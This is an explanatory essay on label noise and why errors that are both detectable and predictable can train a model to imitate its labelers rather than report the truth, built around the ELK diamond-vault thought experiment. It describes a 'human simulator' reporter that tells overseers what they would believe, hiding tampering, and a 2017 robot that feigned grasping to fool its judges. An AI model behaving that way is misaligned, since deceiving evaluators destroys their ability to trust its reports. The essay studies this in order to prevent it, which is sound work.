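# Label errors a model can detect and label errors invisible to both model and labeler

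## Label errors and the two things a model can learn from them

Supervised learning means training a model on examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with an answer called a label, such as "dog". During training, the model produces an answer for the input, a formula called the loss function measures how far that answer is from the label, and an optimization procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. After many thousands of examples, the model usually gives good answers for photographs outside the training set too.

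The loss measures distance from the label, and the label can be wrong. If someone has labeled a picture of a dog "cat", the model lowers its loss by answering "cat". *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods that find bad labels, defines a label error in a dataset of pairs (x, y) as any case where the given label y differs from y\*, the true label of the input x. The paper cites an estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, across ten datasets that researchers commonly use to compare models.

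Labels also reach models less directly. For many tasks nobody can write down the right answer, but a person can tell which of two attempts is better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early system that used such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. Every so often a person watched two short clips and picked the one closer to a backflip, and the system fitted a reward function (a scoring rule) to those choices. It then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the robot to score highly under that rule. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

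Developers now train language models with a mixture of methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three: imitation of written examples, optimization against a reward model that stands in for human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. All three need a labeler, a person, group or program whose judgments count as correct. Lambert calls the reward signal learned from preferences "at best a proxy objective", and mistaken preferences enter it much as mistaken labels enter a dataset.

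### Where wrong labels come from

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use an approach from survey research to split a labeler's error into parts due to the item, the labeler and the occasion.

Some label errors depend on the occasion, such as when the labeler is tired or distracted. A labeler who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is might mark that claim true on one pass and false on the next, and no one could predict this error from the claim itself. Errors from ignorance are more consistent. A labeler with no medical training may reject, every time, the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. Other errors come from items that would give anyone trouble, such as the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk.

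Chew and colleagues tested their model on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus, which raises the chance of an error from roughly 6% at the model's baseline to 35%. This figure probably overstates the effect of ambiguity a little, since the researchers used the labels themselves to identify the ambiguous pairs. The effect also depends on what counts as an error. When the standard was whether labelers later stood by their own answers, ambiguous pairs did slightly better than the rest, because people could disagree with one another without changing their minds. Some questions, such as whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, may have no single true label. The argument about what models learn from errors concerns questions that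 do have one.

Labeling instructions also cause errors. Goswami and colleagues point to flawed guidelines and to definitions that change. Doctors have revised the definition of sepsis, for example, so labels that followed an older version now conflict with current practice. Some paid crowd workers also game the payment scheme, and the resulting errors have little to do with what the workers know.

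A competent, attentive labeler with clear instructions can also go wrong because the evidence is misleading. In 2017, a robot that OpenAI was training to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the people judging the clips rewarded it. Because the researchers noticed this, they were able to fix the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

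### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to examine what happens when nobody notices. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs it. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure compares many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would judge best.

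When footage shows a diamond on its pedestal, the diamond is usually there. But some sequences of actions lead to the same footage because somebody has tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. To extract this information, the developers attach a second output, the reporter, which draws on that computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple scenarios in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, so people watching the video can tell what happened.

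Two different reporters would do well in this training. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", answers with its own best guess about the truth by restating the predictor's picture of the world in human terms. If the predictor kept track of what occupies each point in space, for example, the honest reporter would find the point that holds the diamond and answer "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A labeler simulator, which they call the "human simulator", takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from this distinction and proposes training a model under several grades of oversight, in the hope of getting the answers it would give an ideal evaluator.

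When every label is right, the honest reporter and the labeler simulator give identical answers and have identical loss, so the data don't determine which one training will produce. Christiano and colleagues find that worrying enough on its own, and most of their report looks for something other than the data that might favor honesty. When a label is wrong, the honest reporter has a higher loss because it contradicts the label, while the simulator repeats the mistake and isn't penalized. They therefore say that "if the human ever makes a mistake", the learning process will favor the simulator.

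The preference matters because the two reporters give different answers in the cases where people most need an answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, describes the simplest case. In one world the diamond is safe, and in another a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the footage is the same. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, a labeler simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while an honest reporter answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

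The SmartVault's search procedure can select for such cases, because it looks for plans that are judged good. If the judgment comes from a labeler simulator, a plan that fools people scores as well as one that protects the diamond, and it may be easier to find. The robot hand was a small real example of this pressure. But OpenAI had no reporter to question, so we can't tell from it whether the robot's network represented the missed grasp, or what a reporter would have answered.

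In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues considerably narrow the claim that a single mistake is enough. They attribute the danger to *systematic* error, and they expect that a training method with some independent leaning toward honesty would tolerate a small number of wrong labels. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to teach the honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should do no harm. That is still far stricter than the 3.3% error rate in common benchmarks. They suggest approaching it by penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that have an outsized influence on the result. The essay *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* similarly says that "predictable errors" can give the dishonest policy a lower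 loss. A labeler simulator can gain an advantage only from mistakes it can predict, so the number of wrong labels in a dataset does not measure the danger.

### Three kinds of label noise

Statisticians already classify label errors by what their probability depends on, which is close to classifying them by who could foresee them. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the standard definitions.

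With random noise, every label has the same probability δ of being flipped, and all wrong classes are equally likely, so with K classes each wrong class has probability δ/(K − 1). For example, if a labeler sorting handwritten digits hits a random wrong key nine times in a thousand, each of the nine wrong digits appears on average once in a thousand labels. The images alone would not help anyone guess which labels are wrong.

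With class-dependent noise, the probability that an example gets a particular label depends only on its true class. For example, a labeler might call one wolf in ten a dog, whether the photograph is clear or poor, but almost never call a dog a wolf. A table of these probabilities, with a row for each true class and a column for each label, describes this kind of noise completely.

Input-dependent noise varies from one example to the next, even within a class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. Islam and colleagues create such errors by degrading clean images by known amounts and having a pool of classifiers label the results. Speckles gradually close the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8. A photographed dog loses the detail of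 its fur and snout as the contrast falls, until it resembles the silhouette of a black cat.

Human label errors seem to lean toward the input-dependent kind, but the evidence is modest. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) compared simulated labels with about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small images. Their distance measure is 0 when two sets of labels have the same distribution on every image and 1 when they never overlap. At the lowest noise level they tested, the distance from the human labels was 0.207 for random flipping, 0.196 for class-dependent flipping and 0.180 for input-dependent noise. The order was the same at higher levels. The gaps are small, though, and only about 4.8% of the human labels were wrong, so the researchers had to copy the human errors many times over to match the simulated rates.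 The results suggest that human errors depend on the input to some degree, but they don't establish how much of the error in any particular dataset is of this kind.

The kind of noise also affects how hard the errors are to repair. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) expect random human slips to be "probably easy to fix" and errors on items that people find difficult to be harder to fix. The usual way to find either kind is to train a model on the data and look for labels that fit its predictions poorly.

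Such a method can be judged by its precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and its recall, the share of wrong labels that it flags. If 330 of a dataset's 10,000 labels are wrong, and a method flags 400 labels, 200 of them correctly, its precision is 50% and its recall about 61%. Chibane and colleagues show how both can be low at once. In a toy dataset where one class was nine times as common as the other, they planted five wrong labels in each class. A standard detector gave low trust scores to examples because they were rare, and its ten lowest scores all went to members of the rare class. Those ten could include at most five of the ten planted errors, so precision and recall were each at most 50%.

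Measuring either number requires gold labels, which come from a more reliable process such as expert review, a measured outcome or a checked proof. In the vault story, a trusted person can produce them by operating the vault, staging a tampering that will fool the people watching, and then labeling the footage, knowing what really happened. These labels would penalize a reporter that simulates the observers. Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would be enough, because a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would match the operator's labels but fail on tricks beyond human understanding.

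Gold labels are often just the opinions of better-qualified people. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy examined expert ratings of classroom teaching and found them very unreliable. Hardy also showed that standard metrics computed from poor labels can hide the quality of both the labels and the models.

Overall recall also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. The 200 errors that the method caught in the example might all be misclicks, and the 130 it missed might all be cases where the evidence misled the labeler. That would be a respectable result for cleaning a dataset, but nearly useless to someone worried about the vault. Which wrong labels make training favor the labeler simulator, and can anyone tell them from the rest?

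## What it means for a model to detect a label error

To distinguish label errors a model can detect from those invisible to both model and labeler, researchers must check, for each wrong label, whether the model has a better answer. They can do this in at least four ways, which don't always give the same result.

The way to detect a label error that takes the least compute is to compare the model's answer with the label. Researchers train the model on data that leaves out the item, because a model that has trained on the item may just repeat the label it saw. They then check whether the model's out-of-sample prediction differs from the label. Confident learning and many other automatic methods work this way. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to read off an answer that the model represents but doesn't give. Or they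 can show the model the item with its label and ask whether the label is right, either directly or after letting the model run code, search for sources or reason at length.

Many questions have several right answers, so a model's answer can differ from the label even when the model would judge the label correct if asked. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) uses the noble gases as an example. If the label is "argon" and the model answers "neon", both are correct. A model that produces an answer has to divide its probability among all the correct ones, whereas a model that judges an answer can consider it alone.

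### Four tests, one model

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* how far the tests can disagree. They asked a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, whether the conclusion followed from the premises in each of 1,200 logic problems. It did in half of them. In the other half, a single edit had broken the logic, usually by switching between affirming and denying something. The model answered "yes" every time. If a careless labeler had marked all 1,200 conclusions as valid, asking this model would have exposed none of the 600 wrong labels.

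Yet a probe trained on problems with other logical structures classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. The model's output scores contained much of the same information. In pairs of one valid and one broken conclusion, the valid one had the larger margin of "yes" over "no" 88.7% of the time. The model still answered "yes" to both because all the margins were positive. Moving the cutoff raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. When the model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) before answering, it got 90.2% right.

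A model can also answer "yes" to everything because it can't tell which answers are correct. In another task, the same model judged whether a series of moves on a grid ended at a given point, and it again said "yes" every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin ranked true endpoints above false ones only 54% of the time and the probe only 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

A claim that a model can detect an error is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the test, the budget of computation, tools and time, and a limit on false alarms. Suppose a test gives every label a score for how wrong it looks, and researchers set the cutoff so that the test rejects no more than, say, 5% of correct labels. A wrong label is then a detectable error, for that model, test and budget, if its score passes the cutoff. Without the limit, a model that rejected every label would count as detecting every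 error. This is a practical concern, because Villuri and colleagues found that a change in wording could switch a model from answering "yes" to everything to answering "no" to everything.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's factual knowledge in a similarly relative way. For each question they form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and apply a scoring method S to both:

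K = (number of pairs in which S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (number of pairs)

A model's K can differ widely between scoring methods. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, K was on average 40% higher with a probe than with scores based on the model's output probabilities, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If that right answer were the label, a comparison with the model's own answers would flag it as an error, while the probe would favor it.

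*UQ* (2025), a study of how models handle unsolved questions, found that models that are better at answering questions aren't necessarily better at checking answers. It also found that OpenAI's o3 was better at checking than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model may still be wrong when the tests agree. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten leading models produce something with a stated property and then judge or use it. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered its own question. The models' self-consistency averaged only 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a set of clinical cases, however, the more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Ten models are a small sample, but the result is plausible because a misconception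 can affect both what a model writes and how it judges what it wrote.

### Detectable and predictable errors

Detecting an error means recognizing it after seeing the label, while predicting one means foreseeing the wrong label from the item alone. A wrong label is a predictable error if someone who sees only the item would name that label as the labeler's most likely answer.

Predictability also depends on who is predicting and what they know, so an error that looks random may be easy to foresee for someone who knows something about the labeler. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which systems had to predict the answer that a particular labeler gave to a particular item. One team gave a language model as many of that person's earlier answers as would fit. Other teams used details such as age and nationality.

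We can also know where errors are likely without being able to predict any of them. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, study labelers who choose each label with exactly the probability that it is true. If an item has a 70% chance of belonging to class A and a 30% chance of belonging to class B, such a labeler says "A" 70% of the time. The label is then wrong with probability 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 42%, but "A" is still the best guess for both the true class and the label. In their simulation, 24% of the labels were wrong, mostly near the boundary between the classes. They also prove that a classifier trained on such labels has the same expected error rate as one trained on true labels. Real labelers are unlikely to be so well calibrated, but the result shows why input-dependent noise need not consist of predictable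 errors.

Since detection and prediction are separate abilities, a wrong label can fall into any of four groups.

| | Predictable | Not predictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Detectable** | Labelers with no medical training reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The model has the right answer and can foresee theirs. | A tired labeler marks as false the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. |
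| **Not detectable** | Speckles make a handwritten 5 look like an 8, and both the labeler and the model read it as an 8. | A labeler misclicks on a six-move path that a small model can't follow. |

The errors in the top left cell could reward a model for simulating the labeler, because the model has a better answer and can still predict the label.

A shared error is a wrong label that is also the model's own best guess. The model can usually predict such a label but can't detect that it is wrong, because its own answer matches the label and comparing the two doesn't expose the error. A different test may still detect it, for example if the model can enlarge the image. Occasionally a misclick matches the model's own mistake, producing a shared error that nobody could have predicted.

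An error in the bottom row is invisible if the labeler can't recognize it either, with the checks available. The labeler would notice the misclick on the path by retracing the moves, so that error is not invisible. The speckled 5 is invisible unless someone has kept the clean image. In the vault story, the error from a hacked camera is invisible if no one can build a probe that finds the tampering in the predictor's internal computation.

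### Hard cases

A slip is a wrong label that can't be predicted from the input, such as a misclick. A model can detect a slip easily, but only if it has the right answer. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses a broader category, "random error", which covers lapses of attention and fatigue but also lack of expertise. Errors from lack of expertise don't count as slips here, because a model can often learn to predict them, though the paper's grouping is reasonable for deciding which errors better labelers would avoid.

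Suppose a reviewer has labeled a program "correct". The program is supposed to find the median of a list, but when the list has an even number of entries, it returns the upper of the two middle values. A model reads the code and also judges it correct. Then it writes a test, runs the program on 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gets 3 where it should get 2.5. The model shared the reviewer's error while it could only read the code, and could detect the error once it could run the code. How much checking is needed also depends on who made the mistake. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models have more trouble identifying the errors of stronger models, so a quick reading that catches a weak programmer's bugs may miss a strong one's.

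A model can correctly detect that a label is wrong and still favor another wrong label. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) includes a digital watch labeled "stopwatch" among its examples of label errors in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A model might give this photograph a probability of 10% for "stopwatch", 30% for "digital watch" and 60% for "wall clock". It would have detected the error and ranked the correct label above the given one, but replacing the given label with the model's top answer would introduce a new error. Detection and correction therefore need separate scores whenever there are more than two possible labels.

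The opposite failure, rejecting a correct label, is common on difficult items. In *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) use the fact that mislabeled items tend to be hard to classify, and train models to give less weight to labels to which they assign low probability. This helps find planted errors, but a model can assign an equally low probability to a correct label on an unusual photograph. *Variation in Verification* found that models recognized correct answers less often as problems got harder, while their success at catching wrong answers did not vary predictably with difficulty. When most labels are right, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 330 of 10,000 labels are wrong and a test rejects 5% of the correct ones, it raises about 480 false alarms, so even if it catches every error, its precision is only about 41%.

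All of these cases assume that there is a right answer. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* also counts it as an error when a picture is labeled "mushroom" but fits ImageNet's narrower class "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The label is true, and it is wrong only under a rule that labelers must choose the most specific class. If nobody wrote that rule down, a model's preference for "agaric" reflects a guess about the rule, not a detected error. The model might still predict what labelers will choose, because people can follow a consistent habit without a written rule. But nobody can count the errors in such a case until someone decides when each class applies.

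### Error and legitimate variation

More instructions won't remove every disagreement between labelers. Leonardelli and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says "yeah i can believe that". Of four labelers asked whether it follows that the speaker agrees, two said it does and two said it might or might not. Both readings are reasonable, so the item has a set of valid labels instead of a single true one, and an error is a label outside that set. Votes alone aren't enough to identify the set, because a label that only one person chose may be a mistake or a reasonable reading that the others missed.

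*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the two by asking labelers for reasons. It used 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier labelers had disagreed, which Chew and colleagues later reanalyzed. Four people with training in linguistics decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgments. They saw all the explanations for an item together, including their own, without names. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

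In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two labelers chose "neither" because the first sentence gives no maximum, and both kept that label. A third chose "implied" and later withdrew it. The fourth chose "contradicted", reasoning that 5 or 6 cents is not $5, and also withdrew it, although two of the other three labelers accepted the explanation. Most of the other labelers therefore considered "contradicted" valid even though the labeler who chose it came to see it as an error.

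The 500 pairs received 878 labels, counting each distinct label once per pair, and the labelers later judged 129 of their own labels (14.7%) to be errors. (The paper also reports self-identified errors on 188 pairs, apparently counting every pair on which anyone dropped an explanation, since 129 labels can't cover 188 pairs.) About 1.5 labels per pair remained, so a good deal of the disagreement was legitimate by this standard. Agreement between labelers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers dropped the explanations that the labelers who wrote them no longer accepted. It reached 0.69 when they kept only explanations that at least two of the other three labelers accepted. Part of that last rise is automatic, because the rule discards labels that other labelers reject.

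The definition covers slips and hasty readings, which people recognize when they look again, but a labeler who is confidently wrong will stand by the explanation, and the label will count as valid. VariErr therefore reveals little about invisible errors. The definition is also sensitive to temperament. Chew and colleagues found that whether people rejected their own labels depended far more on the labeler than on the pair being judged. In their model, a labeler one standard deviation above the average had about 3.3 times the average odds of rejecting their own label. That figure is rough because there were only four labelers, but some of the 129 errors probably reflect a readiness to change one's mind.

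Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well various methods could find these errors by having each method rank all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored each ranking by its average precision, which is high when the errors come near the top and would be 14.7 for a random order. GPT-4, which could read the explanations, scored 31.3. Among the methods that used changes in a small model's predictions during training, without access to the explanations, the best scored 22.8. Ranking labels by how often the other labelers had accepted their explanations scored 46.5. Of the 100 labels GPT-4 ranked most suspicious, 46 were errors, and at least 43 of the other 54 were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid answer.

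*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) later gave both rounds to language models. The models explained nearly every one of the three possible labels for each pair, while people had explained only 1.76 on average, so a model's ability to defend a label is poor evidence that the label is valid. Having the models judge the explanations afterwards helped somewhat. In the best setup, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model saw the explanations from all four models at once. It scored 26.8, which beat the training-based method's 22.8 but not GPT-4's earlier result.

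Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing the errors improved the training data. They trained small models to predict how 100 crowd workers had divided their votes on other sentence pairs. Removing the errors that the human labelers had identified made the predictions worse. For one model, a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Removing the labels that the language models had rejected raised this measure in all twelve versions tested, to as much as 0.64, although the predicted proportions of votes mostly became less accurate. This is weaker evidence for the language models' judgment than it seems, because the crowd's votes served as the standard, so a model scored better by predicting any mistake that most of the crowd had made.

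## Why only some errors reward predicting the labeler

An honest reporter and a labeler simulator answer most questions the same way, so labels can favor one over the other only where their answers differ. The argument that a particular group of wrong labels favors the simulator has three premises:

1. Training favors the policy that matches more of the labels.
2. The honest reporter misses a label whenever its own best guess differs from it.
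3. The labeler simulator matches such a label only if it can predict it.

A wrong label rewards predicting the labeler over giving the model's own answer only if the error is both detectable, meaning that the model's own answer differs from the label, and predictable. Both policies miss the label when the labeler makes an unpredictable slip, and both match it when the model shares the labeler's error.

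### A thousand labels

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 100 are wrong. The model can detect and predict 40 of the errors. Another 30 are slips that it can detect but not predict, and it shares the last 30 errors with the labeler. The model has the right answer to the other 900 questions and predicts that the labeler will too.

| Labels | Number | Honest reporter matches | Labeler simulator matches |
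|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong, detectable and predictable | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong, detectable slips | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, shared | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 930 | 970 |

The simulator misses the slips because its best prediction is that the labeler will answer correctly. It outscores the honest reporter by 40, the number of errors that are both detectable and predictable. If 30 correct labels became slips, both totals would fall by 30 and the lead would still be 40.

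Real labelers rarely make the same mistake every time. Suppose they get a certain kind of question wrong 60% of the time, and the model knows both the right answers and the labelers' habit. On 100 such questions, the simulator always gives the wrong answer and matches about 60 labels, while the honest reporter matches about 40. The simulator leads by only 20, even though 60 labels are wrong. If labelers got these questions wrong 40% of the time, the simulator's best prediction would be the right answer, so it would have no lead despite the 40 wrong labels.

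Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version of this. Let η(x) be the probability that the true answer to question x is "yes", and suppose that labelers flip the true answer, whichever it is, with probability f(x). The probability that the label is "yes" is then

η̄(x) = f(x) + (1 − 2f(x)) · η(x)

and subtracting ½ from both sides gives

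η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) · (η(x) − ½).

As long as the labeler's error rate f(x) is below ½, the more likely label is also the more likely truth, because η̄ and η are on the same side of ½. Some questions can therefore be far more error-prone than others without giving any advantage to a model that predicts the labeler.

Such errors still make the truth harder to learn. Where labelers flip 45% of the labels, 1 − 2f(x) is only 0.1. In the worst case, a classifier that matches those labels one percentage point less often than the best possible classifier matches the truth ten points less often. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) also warns about models too simple to get every question right. Such a model has to get some questions wrong to get others right, and uneven noise can change which choice fits the labels best. This makes the model less accurate but doesn't reward it for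 modeling the labeler.

With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority of the labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones if, for every input, the most likely label is also the most likely true answer. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues came close to the limit of this condition in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), where they trained networks on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labeled examples for each correctly labeled one. If the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, the right answer made up about 11% of the labels and each wrong answer about 10%. The networks still got more than 90% of the test digits right, although they needed more data.

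### Probabilities instead of answers

So far each policy has given one answer and scored a match or a miss. Developers usually train classifiers and language models with log loss, also called cross-entropy, which scores probabilities. If the model gives the label a probability of p, its loss is −ln p. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that, with two possible labels, log loss is lowest when the model reports the actual probability of each label, while absolute error is lowest when it puts all its probability on the likelier one.

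Log loss can reward a model for predicting the labeler's errors even when the labeler is usually right. Suppose labelers get a certain kind of question wrong 30% of the time. An honest reporter that assigns 99% probability to the right answer and 1% to the labelers' wrong answer has an expected loss of 0.7 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.01), or about 1.39. A simulator that assigns them 70% and 30% also favors the right answer, but its expected loss is only about 0.61.

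Suppose the honest reporter gives a confidence of 97% on all 1,000 questions, because it is right about 970 of them and wrong only on the shared errors. Its total loss against the labels is 930 × (−ln 0.97) + 70 × (−ln 0.03), or about 274. If it lowers its confidence to 93%, the rate at which its answers match the labels, the loss falls to 254. The simulator, at 97%, has a loss of 135. Allowing for bad labels in general therefore reduces the loss by about 20, and anticipating the labeler's 40 predictable errors reduces it by another 119.

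A model that reports 93% when it is 97% sure has started to predict labels instead of the truth, but only mildly. Its answers stay the same, and developers who know how often labelers make mistakes can recover the 97%. This is harder when the error rate varies between questions, because developers then need to know the rate for each question, as Menon and colleagues show. For example, if labelers flip 20% of the labels on a question and developers want to act only when an answer is at least 90% likely to be true, the right cutoff for the model's reported probability is 74%.

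Some other losses don't reward this kind of hedging. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls a loss noise-tolerant if the same model minimizes it on noisy and on clean labels, and shows that absolute error qualifies under certain kinds of noise. But a noise-tolerant loss wouldn't remove the simulator's advantage in the example. When labelers make a particular mistake most of the time, a model minimizes absolute error by predicting that mistake with certainty.

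These losses don't always prevent memorization either. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that with two of them, accuracy rose quickly and then stalled or fell in several noisy settings as the network fitted the wrong labels. A network that has seen a misclick often enough can reproduce it, and could eventually match all 1,000 labels in the example. That memorization would not help it predict how the labeler will answer a new question, so the comparison between the two policies should use out-of-sample predictions.

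### Learnable mistakes

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the model's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, the model's answer and its score, and whose arrows show what affects what. An evaluator sees some of the facts and forms a best guess about the answer to each question. The model scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

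The evaluator makes a learnable mistake on a question if, given everything the model can see, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely true answer. This is the opposite of the condition in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*. If the model makes the best use of its information, the honest reporter and the simulator give different answers to such questions.

Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. "Robustly capable" means that the agent gets the highest possible expected score however the circumstances change. This is because, when the evaluator's most likely answer to a question is wrong, an agent gets the highest score by giving that answer. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that a robustly capable agent has an almost accurate model of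 its environment, so it doesn't believe the answer it gives.

The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet certain conditions. The agent must make a single decision for a single score, and the best policy must depend on the circumstances. The agent's answer must affect only the score, which isn't true of the SmartVault, where answers help determine which plan the machinery carries out. The agent and its developers must also divide the world into the same variables, and the agent must state one answer instead of a probability.

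The theorem depends mainly on the requirement that the agent be optimal. In the 1,000-label example, a policy that matches 969 labels is not optimal, and even one learnable mistake is enough to rule out the honest reporter. The theorem doesn't quantify how strongly a given number of mistakes pushes a real model toward simulating the labeler.

The proof also allows for a patchwork model that repeats labelers' mistakes about vitamin D and answers every other question honestly. If those were the only learnable mistakes in training, this model would get the highest possible training score, and it might still report a stolen diamond. Only the requirement that the agent also match the evaluator outside training excludes it. Whether training produces a patchwork or a general simulator depends on how the model generalizes, which the theorem doesn't establish.

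Friedl and colleagues separate systematic mistakes, which an agent can learn, from noisy ones, which it can't predict. They write that if the developers make only noisy mistakes, the agent may still have an incentive to be honest. They compare the agent to a football referee who relies on reports from the linesmen and gets a reward for every call that a video review later confirms. The referee does best by making the call most likely to be right given the reports, even though some calls will turn out wrong.

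Perfect feedback during training doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and all the labels are right because the engineer chose code that was easy to judge. A model that predicts correctness and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict get the same score. They differ later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Theorem 5.2 generalizes the example. If the evaluator is flawless in training but makes mistakes in some other circumstances, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

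The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't give its probability. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent between policies, which is unlikely in practice because training starts from a particular model and reaches some policies more easily than others. An independent bias toward honesty could determine which policy training produces when the labels are perfect, but if they contain learnable mistakes, the bias has to be strong enough to outweigh the reward for predicting those mistakes.

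### Where the premises weaken

In the 1,000-label example, the model had the right answer to every correctly labeled question, but a fallible model can also lose matches by being honest when the label is right. Suppose that in each of 100 cases a model is 70% sure that someone has swapped the diamond for a fake, and that 70 of the diamonds are fakes. Labelers miss 40% of the fakes but never label a real diamond "fake", so they label 42 diamonds "fake" and 58 "real". The honest reporter answers "fake" every time and matches 42 labels. The simulator answers "real" every time and matches 58, of which 28 are errors and 30 are correct labels that the model thought were probably wrong.

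Menon and colleagues' result doesn't apply to the honest reporter here, because it requires labelers to flip both answers at the same rate. Mistakes in the vault are plausibly one-sided, since a good fake is designed to pass as real and nobody is trying to make a real diamond look fake. In this case, correcting the 28 errors would solve the problem, because "fake" would become the more likely label.

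Correcting labels doesn't help if the model is wrong about who is mistaken. Suppose the model can predict the labelers' answers on 20 of the 900 correctly labeled questions, but wrongly believes those answers repeat a myth. The honest reporter now matches only 910 labels, and the simulator's lead grows to 60. Training could close the gap by correcting the model's belief, which would be the right outcome, but it could also teach the model to defer to people it thinks are wrong, because the labels fit both.

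Wrong labels can also change what a model believes. If a model's only information about vitamin D comes from labelers who reject the true claim about fractures, it will probably learn that the claim is false. The error is predictable, but the model doesn't recognize it as an error, so an honest reporter repeats it. Such errors make the model less accurate but not less honest. A stronger model might recognize some of them, which would increase the simulator's advantage over the honest reporter.

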